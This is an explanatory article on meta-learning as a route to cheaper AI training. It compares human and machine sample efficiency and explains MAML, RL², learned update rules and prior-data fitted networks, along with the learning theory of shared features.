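# Meta-learning as a route to cheaper training of capable AI systems

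## Training cost and learning to learn

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a family of machine learning methods that train a system on many different learning problems so that it can pick up a new one from fewer attempts. The system becomes good at learning tasks of a certain kind, whereas ordinary training teaches it to do a particular task. The idea dates back to at least 1987, when Jürgen Schmidhuber wrote a thesis on "learning how to learn". In *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) connect its revival to the rise of deep learning, which brought much larger datasets and more computing power.

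Meta-learning interests people who forecast advanced AI because some of their forecasts depend on the cost of training. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, lists it among the ways training might turn out far cheaper than a brute-force estimate suggests. But training the fast learner in the first place is expensive, so forecasters also count meta-learning as a cost. Whether it saves anything overall depends largely on which costs one includes.

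### The price of a trial

Most current AI systems learn by repetition. A neural network starts with random weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), attempts the task, and receives a correct answer or a score. A training algorithm, usually a version of stochastic gradient descent, then shifts the weights slightly in a direction that would have improved the result. Each attempt or example is called a trial. In Karnofsky's illustration, a speech recogniser goes through millions of trials, each consisting of an audio clip, a guess at the words, and then the correct words.

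Trials cost computation, which the field counts in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on a computer. To a first approximation the bill is a product:

training computation = FLOP per second × seconds per trial × number of trials

The seconds here are subjective seconds. A subjective second is the amount of processing a model does on a stretch of a task that would take a human one second. A datacentre may get through an hour of simulated driving in a moment, but it still has to do an hour's worth of processing.

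*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot cook that arrives in an unfamiliar kitchen and has to find out where things are kept, such as pots in a cabinet or spices on a high shelf. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the robot's network does 10^12 FLOP per second, that one attempt at fetching everything for an omelette takes 100 seconds, and that a robot with random weights needs 10,000 attempts before it is reliable. Each attempt then takes 10^14 FLOP, and learning the kitchen requires 10^18, which is not much computation. The bigger problem is that the attempts would take nearly twelve days of continuous fetching in somebody's home, a lot of it more or less random at the start.

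Halving any factor halves the cost, but some factors are easier to cut than others. Seconds per trial depends mostly on the task. A million tries at an hour-long task cost 3,600 times as much as a million tries at a one-second task, though Karnofsky points out that some long tasks can be broken into short ones. For example, a model that has learned to write a good next sentence can write an essay by doing so repeatedly. FLOP per second depends on the size of the model, and capable models tend to be large. The remaining factor is the number of trials, and machines have seemed to need far more of them than people do.

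### How much practice people and machines need

The best-known figures comparing human and AI training time come from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy on when a transformative AI system might become affordable to train. Esports players generally practise for a few years to reach professional level at games like StarCraft or Dota. DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar trained for 400,000 subjective years, and OpenAI Five, which played Dota, trained for 7,000. The language model GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person about 3,000 years to read.

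If a professional needs four years of practice, AlphaStar needed 100,000 times as much. A version of AlphaStar that learned at the human rate, with the other two factors unchanged, would have cost a hundred-thousandth as much to train. This potential saving is the attraction of sample efficiency, the field's term for how few trials a learner needs to reach a given performance.

These figures are historical and somewhat uncertain. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, puts AlphaStar's experience at roughly 18 years of human games plus 13,300 years of self-play, one-thirtieth of Cotra's number. By that estimate, AlphaStar still had thousands of times as much experience as a human professional.

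For language, the gap seems to have grown. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, put it at a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person who takes in 2,000 words an hour will have encountered about 200 million by adulthood, while the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. By those figures, the ratio is at least 50,000 and perhaps close to a million.

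*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* objects strongly that humans and networks start from different places. A person who sits down to StarCraft already has years of experience with objects, goals and other people, plus whatever evolution built in. A network with random weights has to acquire all of that while also learning the game. Patel has two answers. The human genome holds about 3 gigabytes and the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so evolution could hardly have passed down anything like a trained network. And models already trained on trillions of tokens still need worked examples from hundreds of experts for each further skill. Steven Byrnes, whose views the LessWrong post discusses, makes a narrower reply in the comments. Byrnes grants that it is unfair to compare a teenager's thirty hours of driving practice with a self-driving company's data, since the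 teenager also has a lifetime of other experience, but replies that nobody has an algorithm that could spend eighteen years in virtual worlds, with books and videos, and then learn to drive in thirty hours. This seems right, and it is compatible with the objection, because the raw totals exaggerate a real difference between human and machine learning.

Recent experiments with unfamiliar games can roughly separate the effects of prior experience and new practice. In *PlayTrain*, Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026) had 20 people play eight small video games for 100 seconds each, with instructions only about the controls, and then trained networks from random weights on the same games. The better of two standard algorithms matched the average human score after 1 million steps on a clone of Flappy Bird and after 81 million on a platform game called coinrun. On two of the eight games, neither algorithm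 reached the human average.

Models with a great deal of earlier training behave differently. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used simple grid games whose objects appear only as colours, so a player has to discover what each one does. The median number of steps to a first win on a level, averaged over the games, was 73 for people, 65 for the language model DeepSeek V4-Pro and 4,657 for a network trained from scratch. One game accounts for most of the network's average, and on another game the same kind of network needed only 215 steps. DeepSeek V4-Pro had no training on the individual games, but its prompt described grid games in general and gave some hints about discovering rules.

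Results on the puzzle set ARC-AGI-3 are similar. Its games come without instructions, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures human efficiency by the number of actions people take on their first attempt, including those spent working out what to do. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected this measure to continue to distinguish people from machines. By November, its *Results* (2026) listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% on the same set, and models from Google and Anthropic above 97%.

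*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gave human players and models five or ten attempts at text games with deliberately perverse rules (in one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion). The best human score was 84.3 on a normalised scale, against 80.1 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but the model had the higher average across attempts, at 61.0 against 53.5. On small games with fixed rules, the best models therefore now need about as little practice as a person does, although only after earlier training equivalent to tens of thousands of childhoods.

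### The inner loop and the outer loop

Something in that earlier training made the models quick to learn. Meta-learning is the attempt to create this ability on purpose, as in the example of the robot cook.

If the robot trains in a single kitchen and then continues learning in the next, the first stage does not account for the later learning, as Beck and colleagues note. A robot that has memorised one kitchen scores perfectly in that stage, however slowly it would adjust to another. Meta-learning instead uses many practice kitchens and two loops, one inside the other.

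In the inner loop, the robot learns one kitchen. It tries to fetch the ingredients, opens the wrong cupboard, tries again, and gradually improves. This series of trials is one learning run. The outer loop then uses the result to change the learner itself, so that the next run, in a different kitchen, will go a little better. After thousands of runs, the robot may have learned that pans tend to be near the stove and that it helps to look in every cupboard before starting to cook. It still has to search for the pans in a new house, but it finds them quickly.

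Meta-training means running the outer loop over many tasks. The task distribution is the range of kitchens from which the practice kitchens are drawn, along with how often each kind occurs. A fair test uses held-out tasks, meaning kitchens that played no part in meta-training. The scheme also applies to tasks without a robot. In an example from Hoppmann and Scholz, each task is to learn to distinguish two kinds of animal from a handful of labelled pictures. There are far too few pictures to train an ordinary network on cats and horses alone, but a learner can reuse skills from telling cats from dogs, since the two tasks call for much the same skills.

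What the robot learns about learning depends on how the outer loop scores its attempts. In Beck and colleagues' formal version, the outer loop adjusts the learner to maximise its expected total score on a task drawn at random from the distribution, and the designer can exclude the first K attempts in each learning run from that total. If K is zero, every attempt counts, so the robot has to behave sensibly from the start. Excluding a few attempts makes meta-training favour bolder exploration, because early failures don't matter as long as the robot ends up knowing the kitchen.

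The outer loop usually relies on the same slow trial and error as ordinary training, but each of its data points is an entire learning run. If a robot gets 100 attempts per kitchen and each attempt takes 100 subjective seconds, the outer loop gets one data point every 10,000 seconds, while ordinary training gets one every 100. The outer loop also makes the learner less general by fitting it to the tasks it has seen. A robot that has become very good at learning domestic kitchens may do worse than a plain learner in a ship's galley.

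### Three quantities

Suppose meta-training cuts the number of trials the robot needs in a new kitchen from 10,000 to 100. Suppose also that meta-training consists of 10,000 learning runs of 100 trials each. Each run takes 10^16 FLOP, so meta-training takes 10^20 FLOP.

| | From random weights | After meta-training |
|---|---|---|
| Trials per new kitchen | 10,000 | 100 |
| Computation per new kitchen | 10^18 FLOP | 10^16 FLOP |
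| Total computation, one new kitchen | 10^18 FLOP | about 10^20 FLOP |
| Total computation, 1,000 new kitchens | 10^21 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP |

This cuts the number of trials a hundredfold, but for an owner with a single kitchen it increases total computation a hundredfold. The total includes the computation for meta-training and for every new task, so meta-training reduces the total only if there are enough new tasks. Patel makes the same point about language models: their training can be extremely inefficient and still be worthwhile, because its cost is spread over billions of sessions.

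In the table, trials and computation per new task fall together only because the robot's network stayed the same size. If the fast learner needs a network that does 10^14 FLOP per second, its 100 trials use 10^18 FLOP, as much as the slow learner's 10,000 trials. Sample efficiency has then improved a hundredfold, while compute efficiency (how little computation a learner needs to reach a given performance) is unchanged. Something similar happened in ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra took about half as many actions as the median person, in a run over the test games that cost $17,332. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, and most of that was for their time. A learner can also reduce its real-world trials by rehearsing in its own simulation, but the rehearsals still use computation.

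Training a model to learn quickly can cost far more than having it learn a single task. In 2020, Cotra estimated the cost of training a model to learn a new video game as quickly as a person does. The estimate assumed that the model would be between a bee's brain and a mouse's brain in size, and that judging how well it was learning would take an hour of play. An hour of play would use 3.6 × 10^14 FLOP, a fraction of a cent at Cotra's assumed price, while all of meta-training would use 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million. Cotra thought it unsurprising that nobody had done this, given how little a model that learns video games quickly would be worth.

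Which quantity matters depends on the purpose. Someone training a robot in a real kitchen will want fewer trials, because trials break plates, and may not care how much computation meta-training used. Someone forecasting when a very capable system will become affordable needs the total computation, which a large saving in trials might not reduce at all. Any claim about learning to learn should therefore be assessed by how much the method reduces the trials per new task, the computation per new task, and the total computation including meta-training.

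## Four methods of meta-learning

The outer loop can improve a learner by changing any of several parts. It might give the robot cook better starting weights for each kitchen, a memory of what it has tried, or a better rule for adjusting weights after a mistake. For prediction problems, it can also build in assumptions about what new data will look like. Each option has a well-known method, and the methods differ considerably in how much work remains to be done on the new task.

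### A starting point for the weights

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) proposed learning a network's initial weights instead of setting them randomly, since random weights suit no particular task. The method, MAML, leaves the network's architecture and training algorithm unchanged. Meta-training only finds initial weights from which a few steps of ordinary gradient descent greatly improve performance on a new task.

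Each round of meta-training draws a batch of tasks. For each task, the inner loop starts from the shared weights w and takes one or more steps down the slope of the task's loss, which measures error:

w′ = w − α × (slope of the task's loss at w)

Here α sets the size of the step, and w′ is a copy of the network adapted to that task. MAML measures the loss of this copy on fresh examples from the same task. The outer loop adds up these losses over the batch and adjusts the shared weights to reduce the total:

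w ← w − β × (slope of the summed losses at w′, with respect to w)

Training then discards the adapted copies and starts the next round from the new w. The score does not include how well the shared weights perform before adapting.

Taking the derivative with respect to w requires the most computation. The adapted weights, w′, depend on w both directly and through the slope that the inner step followed. Calculating how w′ responds to a small change in w therefore requires the rate of change of that slope, which is a second derivative.

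This is easier to see with one weight and two invented tasks. Task A has the loss w², which is lowest at w = 0. Task B has a much steeper loss, 4(w − 10)², which is lowest at w = 10. Both α and β are 0.1, and the shared weight starts at 5.

In task A, the slope at 5 is 10, so the inner step moves the weight to 4 and the loss falls from 25 to 16. In task B, the slope is −40, so the weight moves to 9 and the loss falls from 100 to 4. The slopes at the adapted weights are 8 and −8, but raising the starting weight by 1 would raise the adapted weight by only 0.8 in task A and 0.2 in task B. Each factor is 1 minus α times the second derivative, which is 2 for A and 8 for B. The outer-loop slope is therefore 8 × 0.8 − 8 × 0.2 = 4.8, and the shared weight moves from 5 to 4.52.

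Further updates bring it down to 2, much closer to A's solution than to B's, because one step removes four-fifths of the distance to the solution in task B but only one-fifth in task A. Joint training, which minimises the sum of the two losses without any inner step, would settle at 8.

| Training | Starting weight reached | Summed loss before adapting | Summed loss after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
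| Joint training | 8 | 80 | 41.6 |
| First-order MAML | 5 | 125 | 20 |
| Full MAML | 2 | 260 | 12.8 |

MAML's starting weight is the worst of the three before the inner step and the best after it.

First-order MAML saves computation by leaving out the second derivatives, which amounts to replacing the factors 0.8 and 0.2 with 1. In the example, the two slopes then cancel at 5, and the weight stays there however long training continues. *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) describes this bias as irreducible. In real networks it seems to matter much less. Finn and colleagues tested both versions on a standard image problem, in which a network has to tell five kinds of object apart after seeing one labelled picture of each. Full MAML got 48.7% right and the first-order version 48.1%. With five pictures of each kind, both scored about 63%. Leaving out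 the second derivatives made the network computation roughly 33% faster. Finn and colleagues suggest that the networks they used are almost linear over short distances, so their second derivatives are close to zero.

Full MAML also needs more computation with each additional inner step, since it has to differentiate through all of them. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman consider it poorly suited to tasks that need many steps (*On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, 2018). Their simple alternative, Reptile, repeatedly picks a task, trains on it for k steps, and moves the shared weights part of the way towards the result. With k = 1, this is the same as joint training, and in the two-task example it would settle at 8. With k = 2 it would settle at about 7.3, and with a very large k at 5, midway between the solutions.

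To explain why this teaches a network to learn quickly, Nichol and colleagues approximated the updates of all three methods for small steps and found the same two main terms in each. One reduces the average loss over tasks, as joint training does. The other makes the slopes from different batches of the same task point in similar directions, so that a step that helps on one batch also helps on another. Relative to the first term, with two steps per task, the second has twice as much weight in full MAML as in the first-order version, and four times as much as in Reptile.

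MAML learns a new task through ordinary training, but from unusually good starting weights. Finn and colleagues meta-trained a network on sine waves of different heights and phases. Given a handful of points from one half of a new wave, the network could then fill in the other half. In reinforcement learning, where the network learns from rewards, each gradient step needs fresh attempts made with the latest weights. Most of their simulated running robots made 20 attempts per step.

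Hoppmann and Scholz point out that MAML assumes the best weights for different tasks lie close enough together for a few steps to reach any of them. This is a strong assumption for networks with very many weights. They also cite evidence that the early layers of a MAML-trained network hardly change when it adapts to a new task. Much of what MAML learns may therefore be generally useful features, which is closer to what ordinary pretraining provides than the theory suggests.

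### A network that learns in its memory

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) describe methods that take no gradient steps on the new task. Both use recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one time step to the next. At each step, the RL² network receives the current observation, its previous action, the reward that followed, and a signal for whether the attempt has ended. Its internal state carries over between attempts and resets only when the task changes.

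The outer loop is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that increases the total reward over all the attempts in a learning run. A robot cook that ignored its earlier attempts would follow the same routine in every kitchen and do badly in most of them, so meta-training favours weights that use past experience. In a new kitchen the weights stay fixed, but if the robot opens the wrong cupboard, the failure changes its internal state, which leads to a different action next time.

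The learning algorithm is then the computation that the fixed weights perform on that state, and it can differ greatly from the algorithm that trained them. Wang and colleagues tested this on bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses between levers with unknown payouts. Their network relied more on recent results when the odds changed quickly within a run than when they changed slowly, although its input didn't indicate which kind of run it was in. When they removed the reward from the input, performance fell to chance.

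Another of their games had eleven levers. Nine gave a reward of 1, one gave 5, and the last gave a very small reward whose exact size revealed which lever gave 5. The trained network pulled the informative lever first, then the best one for the remaining four pulls. Its first pull earned 0.55 on average, while a random pull of one of the other levers would have earned 1.4. Wang and colleagues had not programmed this strategy. The network learned to give up immediate reward for information because the outer loop rewarded the total over all five pulls.

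Duan and colleagues also trained a network to navigate mazes with a first-person view. It made two attempts at each maze, and the layout and target stayed the same between attempts. In mazes it had not trained on, successful first attempts took 52 steps on average and successful second attempts took 39. The network still sometimes failed to retain the target's location and searched for it again.

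Learning a new task with this method takes very little compute, since each action requires one pass through a fixed network. Almost all the compute goes to meta-training. Wang and colleagues' simplest network trained on 20,000 learning runs of 100 pulls each, or 2 million pulls, to become good at a game that lasts 100 pulls. For their bandit problems, Duan and colleagues used a batch size of 250,000 and up to 1,000 updates. If the batch size counts single pulls, meta-training took up to 250 million pulls, for learning runs of at most 500 pulls.

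Even so, the outer loop did not always find the best learner that the network could represent. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, RL² earned 438.9 on average, while the Gittins index, a strategy derived mathematically for bandit problems, earned 463.7. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins strategy, and it performed as well as the original. The network therefore had enough capacity, and the weak point was the reinforcement learning in the outer loop. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem with a harder task, in which a network had to learn from one try which of two unfamiliar pictures brought a reward. Their best design mastered the task from only 43% of random starts.

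A learner of this kind is also fitted closely to its training tasks. Wang and colleagues trained networks on pairs of levers whose odds always summed to 1. On pairs with unrelated odds, these networks did worse than a network trained on such pairs. Evidence is mixed on whether MAML copes better with unfamiliar tasks, as it might if, as Nichol and colleagues argue, it can always fall back on gradient descent. Hoppmann and Scholz cite tests in which MAML solved nearly all of a set of robot-arm tasks. On simulated running tasks outside the training distribution, however, it scored about −500, while memory-based methods scored about −100. Falling back on gradient descent does not help much if it needs more steps than the new task allows.

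### A learned update rule

Gradient descent is a rule designed by people that multiplies the slope by a step size and subtracts the result from the weight. *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016) replaced this rule with a small recurrent network, the optimiser. It takes in the slope of the loss for a single weight in the network being trained and outputs the change to make to that weight. The same optimiser handles every weight but keeps a separate memory for each, so it can respond to a weight's whole history of slopes.

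In each round of meta-training, the outer loop has the optimiser train a network with random initial weights for 100 steps. It adds up the losses, works out how the optimiser's own weights affected the sum, and adjusts those weights to make the sum smaller. Andrychowicz and colleagues counted the loss at every step partly because they differentiated through the run in stretches of 20 steps, and the earlier stretches would have provided no information if only the final loss had counted. Counting every step also rewards speed, because a run in which the loss drops early has a smaller sum than one that reaches the same final loss slowly.

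Second derivatives come up here as well, because each change the optimiser makes affects the slopes it will receive later. A full calculation would have to track this effect, but Andrychowicz and colleagues ignored it, much as first-order MAML does.

Training on a new task takes more work with a learned rule than with the other methods, because it still requires a full training run from random weights. Each step also requires running the optimiser. The version in the 2016 paper had two layers of 20 units, so it had to store at least 40 numbers for every weight of the network being trained. A learned rule is worthwhile only if it saves enough steps to make up for the extra computation and memory.

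Learning an update rule is attractive because the rule contains little knowledge about any particular task, so it could be useful on very different ones. Learned rules transfer to varying degrees. Andrychowicz and colleagues' optimiser still worked on somewhat larger networks but failed when they changed the mathematical function inside each unit.

Some methods extend the idea to the training target. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a network to predict future reward and use the prediction to judge its actions. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh and colleagues, 2020) lets the outer loop decide what the network should predict and how it should learn from the prediction. The resulting rule transferred from toy environments to Atari games. Beck and colleagues put such work in a separate category from MAML and RL² because its goal is a general-purpose algorithm for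 long training runs rather than one for a narrow family of tasks.

### A learned prior

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a set of probabilities assigned to the possible explanations before any data come in. Bayes' theorem then updates these probabilities as data arrive. For a dataset D and a new input x, the Bayesian prediction of the label y averages over all the tasks t that might have produced the data:

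p(y | x, D) = sum over t of p(y | x, t) × p(t | D)

The formula is simple, but the sum usually has far too many terms to compute. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced prior-data fitted networks, which are trained to output the answer directly.

The designer first writes the prior as a program that generates random tasks. Meta-training then repeatedly draws a task, generates a small dataset from it, hides some of the labels, and has the network predict them from the remaining examples. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true label. After meta-training, the user supplies a real training set and an unlabelled input, and the network returns a prediction in one pass without changing its weights.

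Another invented example, this time with coins, shows why this approximates Bayesian prediction. Suppose the program generates 800 coins, of which 400 are fair and 400 have heads on both sides. The network sees two tosses of a coin and has to predict the third. All 400 two-headed coins start with two heads, and so do about 100 of the fair ones. The third toss will be heads for all 400 two-headed coins and about 50 of those 100 fair ones, or about 450 out of 500. After seeing two heads, the network therefore gets the lowest loss by predicting heads with a probability of 90%.

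Bayes' theorem gives the same number. After two heads, the coin has an 80% chance of being two-headed, and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The network only has to match the frequencies in the generated data, which already follow the Bayesian prediction, so it never needs to calculate the 80%. Müller and colleagues prove more generally that the loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the Bayesian ones for every possible dataset. This assumes that the network can represent those probabilities and that training finds them.

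Trained networks come close to the exact answer where it is known. Müller and colleagues compared theirs with a Gaussian process, a statistical model of smooth curves whose Bayesian predictions have an exact formula, and the two sets of confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable. Accuracy improved with the number of synthetic datasets in meta-training. *Universal priors* (2026) reports similarly close agreement in a different estimation problem, using simple priors with 2, 5 or 10 possible explanations. But *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) found that the approximation became harder as the data gained dimensions and the prior gained components, and real problems tend to have many of both.

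Meta-training can greatly reduce the computation needed for a new task. For a Gaussian process with unknown settings, where no exact formula exists, Müller and colleagues' network came closer to the right answer than two standard methods. It was more than 200 times as fast as one and at least 1,000 times as fast as the other. These speeds leave out the computation for meta-training. The value of meta-training also depends on the prior. For example, a network trained only on two-headed and fair coins will badly misjudge a coin that lands heads 70% of the time.

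Like RL² networks, prior-data fitted networks handle a new task with fixed weights, learning from the input. But a prior-data fitted network makes predictions from a dataset it is given, whereas an RL² network also has to choose its next action.

### Borderline cases

Several other kinds of training also make later learning faster, and researchers disagree about which of them count as meta-learning. Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, admit that the term is hard to define. Sebastian Thrun's older definition includes any learner whose performance on a family of tasks improves with the number of tasks it has seen, which includes much that few people would now call meta-learning. Hospedales and colleagues require an explicit outer objective and training that optimises the inner learner directly for that objective. For questions about cost, the useful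 part of their definition is the requirement that an outer loop score the learner on how well it learns.

By that standard, ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning doesn't qualify, for the same reason that training the robot cook in a single kitchen doesn't. In *Learning to Learn with Gradients*, Finn (2018) calls pretraining wildly successful but notes that it performs poorly when the new task has only a handful of examples. In the test with one picture of each object, a fine-tuned network scored 28.9% and MAML scored 48.7%, while guessing would score 20%. On some of the simulated running tasks, pretraining was worse than starting from random weights.

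Sine waves show the difference clearly. If the phase is completely random, the waves average to a flat line at zero, so a network trained jointly on all of them learns to output zero. Nichol and colleagues point out that networks trained with MAML or Reptile also output roughly zero before they see a new wave. Unlike the jointly trained network, however, they have internal features that let them fit the new wave from ten points.

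These comparisons used small networks and narrow tasks, and pretraining can produce fast learners without an objective designed for fast learning. Hoppmann and Scholz note that very large pretrained models increasingly show abilities that researchers once needed special training schemes to obtain. The obvious case is language models that learn a task from examples in their input.

Training on many tasks at once also lacks the necessary outer loop. It aims for good performance on a fixed set of known tasks and is usually tested on new examples from those tasks. *Learning with Limited Samples* (2022) contrasts this with meta-learning, in which tasks share only the settings that shape learning, and each new task gets its own adapted weights. The two methods can differ very little, however. Reptile is exactly joint training when it takes one step per task, and changing that single number to two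 makes it a meta-learning method.

Hyperparameter search has an outer loop. An engineer trains a network several times with different settings, such as the step size, and keeps whichever gives the best result. If every run has the same limited number of trials, the search favors settings that make the network learn quickly. Hospedales and colleagues count versions that adjust the settings by gradient descent as meta-learning but exclude random search, mostly because researchers rarely use the term for it. The exclusion seems a little arbitrary, since both do the same job. For cost, it matters more that a search usually tunes a few numbers for one task, so it saves trials on other tasks only if the same settings suit them.

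Biological evolution is the least clear case. It has something like an outer loop, with genomes in place of initial weights and lifetimes in place of learning runs. The lack of gradients doesn't rule it out, since Schmidhuber's 1987 proposal used an evolutionary algorithm. But natural selection favours faster learning only if it leads to more offspring. In a stable environment, an instinct that requires no learning may do better, just as memorising works for a robot that trains in a single kitchen. Evolution therefore favours fast learning only to the extent that conditions vary between lifetimes in ways an animal can learn about. It doesn't meet Hospedales and colleagues' definition, which requires an explicit objective, but it passes the looser test for at least some species.

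All four of the main methods pass, though they divide the cost between meta-training and the new task in different ways.

| Method | What meta-training produces | What changes on a new task | Main cost of meta-training | Cost of a new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | Initial weights | The weights, over a few steps | Differentiating through the inner steps | A few gradient steps |
| RL² | A network that learns in its memory | The internal state | Very many practice runs | One pass per action |
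| Learned update rule | A rule for changing weights | The weights, over a full training run | Training many other networks | A full, hopefully shorter, training run |
| Prior-data fitted network | A predictor fitted to a prior | Only the input | Training on synthetic datasets | One pass over the training set |

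## Why shared structure among tasks saves trials

All four methods depend on tasks sharing structure that the learner can work out once and reuse. Learning theory gives estimates of how much this reuse can reduce the number of trials. Most results concern prediction from labelled examples, where each example is one trial. They also assume that tasks share exactly the structure the theorist has specified, which real tasks rarely do.

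### Splitting the cost of features

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) set out a framework that much later work builds on. Every learner needs some bias, meaning a restricted set of candidate answers to search. If the set is too large, the learner needs many examples to choose among the candidates, and if it is too small, it may not contain a good answer. Engineers usually supply the bias themselves, such as by choosing which features of an image a program should look at. In Baxter's model, the learner instead receives a family of candidate sets and examples from n tasks drawn from one task distribution. It picks a set that contains good answers to all n tasks, then searches only that set when given a new task.

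Baxter applies this to a neural network whose lower layers compute k features of the input, using W weights that all tasks share. Each task has its own output layer, which combines the features using about k further weights. For a fixed accuracy, the number of examples needed per task is at most proportional to

k + W/n

The k term doesn't shrink as tasks are added, because each task has to fit its own output weights. The W/n term is each task's share of the examples needed to learn the features. If k is 10 and W is 100,000, then ignoring the constant of proportionality, a single task needs 100,010 examples, 100 tasks learned together need 1,010 each, and 10,000 tasks need 20 each. The total across all tasks is nk + W, roughly the number of weights in the whole network. For networks of simple on-off units, Baxter also proved a lower bound of nearly the same form, so no algorithm can do much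 better on every set of tasks.

This covers only the n tasks in the training set. For the features to work on new tasks, the learner must have seen enough different tasks, and the theory is much weaker on how many are enough. Baxter could guarantee success only with a number of tasks proportional to W (100,000 in the example), but could not show that so many are necessary, and they probably aren't. In an earlier experiment by Baxter and Bartlett, features learned from 400 Japanese characters were good enough to classify about 2,600 unseen ones, although the features had several hundred thousand weights.

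The guarantee also applies only to the average error over the task distribution. An average error of 1% could mean a 10% error on one new task in ten and no error on the rest.

### A thousand inputs and ten useful features

Du, Hu and colleagues (2020) explain in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* that the best earlier bounds improved with the number of training tasks but not with the number of examples per task. This is unavoidable if the only assumption is that tasks are drawn at random from the same distribution, because no amount of data on the tasks already seen will reveal what the unseen ones need. Yet people often learn useful features from a few tasks with a lot of data each. Du and colleagues explained this by adding assumptions about how well the training tasks cover what a new task might need, as did Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020) at about the same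 time in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*.

In the basic model, each input is a list of d numbers, and the answer is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The weights differ between tasks, but in every task the answer depends on the input through the same k features, each a weighted sum of the d numbers. For example, the input might be 1,000 measurements of a patient, and the features might be ten combinations of those measurements that matter for every diagnosis.

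A learner that starts from scratch has d weights to fit. Its excess error, the amount by which it does worse than the best possible predictor, falls roughly as d/n, where n is now the number of examples of the new task. A learner that already knows the features has only k weights to fit, so its error falls as k/n. But it has to get the features from somewhere, and errors in them carry over to the new task. If N is the total number of source examples, pooled from all the training tasks, then roughly

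excess error on the new task = dk/N + k/n

The product dk appears because it takes about that many numbers to specify k weighted sums of d inputs.

If d = 1,000, k = 10, all constants are one, and the target excess error is 0.01, then learning a task from scratch requires 1,000/n = 0.01, or 100,000 examples. With shared features, if each of the two terms gets half of the permitted error, a new task requires 10/n = 0.005, or 2,000 examples, a fiftieth as many. The source term requires 10,000/N = 0.005, or 2 million source examples, enough to learn 20 tasks from scratch. Each new task saves 98,000 examples, so the total saved exceeds the number of source examples only from the 21st new task onwards. If the training tasks were worth learning anyway, the savings begin with the first new task.

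More source data would help further, but even with perfect features, the new task would still need 1,000 examples because ten weights remain to be fitted. The saving therefore cannot exceed a factor of d/k, which is 100 here.

Too little source data is a more serious problem. With 1 million source examples, the source term alone would be 0.01, and no number of examples of the new task could bring the total below the target while the features stayed fixed. Even with 2 million, a learner that keeps its imperfect features falls behind one that started from scratch, in the example at about 198,000 examples of the new task. Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan connect this to negative transfer, the common finding that reusing earlier learning can worsen performance on a new task.

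The exact theorem from Du and colleagues requires at least 2k training tasks, each with well over d examples, so the example needs at least 20 tasks with well over 1,000 examples each (200 tasks with 10,000 each should be enough). The inputs in the training tasks must vary in every direction in which the new task's inputs vary. The new task must also be a random one that doesn't depend heavily on any single feature. For a new task chosen in advance, the guarantee can be up to k times worse. The source term also has a logarithmic factor, which the example leaves out.

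The source term in Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan's result is weaker, at dk²/N, and would raise the requirement from 2 million source examples to 20 million. But Du and colleagues assume that the learner can find the best-fitting features, which may be a hard search, whereas Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan's result covers an algorithm that is easy to run. This algorithm weights each input by the square of its answer and finds the k directions in which the weighted inputs vary most. It works because a large answer, whether positive or negative, usually comes from an input in which the useful features are large.

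The algorithm can learn the features even when each task has too few examples to be learned on its own. It then needs a number of tasks roughly proportional to dk, and inputs that follow a normal distribution. Without such assumptions, learning from very small tasks can require many more of them. Even and Massoulié (2025), in *Meta-learning of shared linear representations beyond well-specified linear regression*, studied a broader class of problems with a single example per task, and the number of tasks their estimator needs grows exponentially with k.

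The right source term took time to establish. *Learning with Shared Representations* (2024) notes that earlier analyses had not identified the optimal rate, even when the training tasks represent every feature well. In *The Geometry of Multitask Learning*, Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe (2026) give matching upper and lower bounds for linear regression over a wide range of conditions. When the tasks spread evenly over the features, the squared error in the features is dk/N, so the estimate of 2 million holds, apart from constants.

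### Tasks can be too similar or too different

How evenly the training tasks cover the features matters a great deal. Cai and colleagues give an extreme case with two features, where one training task uses only the second feature and all the others use only the first. The squared error in the second feature is then about d/n, where n is the number of examples in that one task, because data from the other tasks don't help estimate it.

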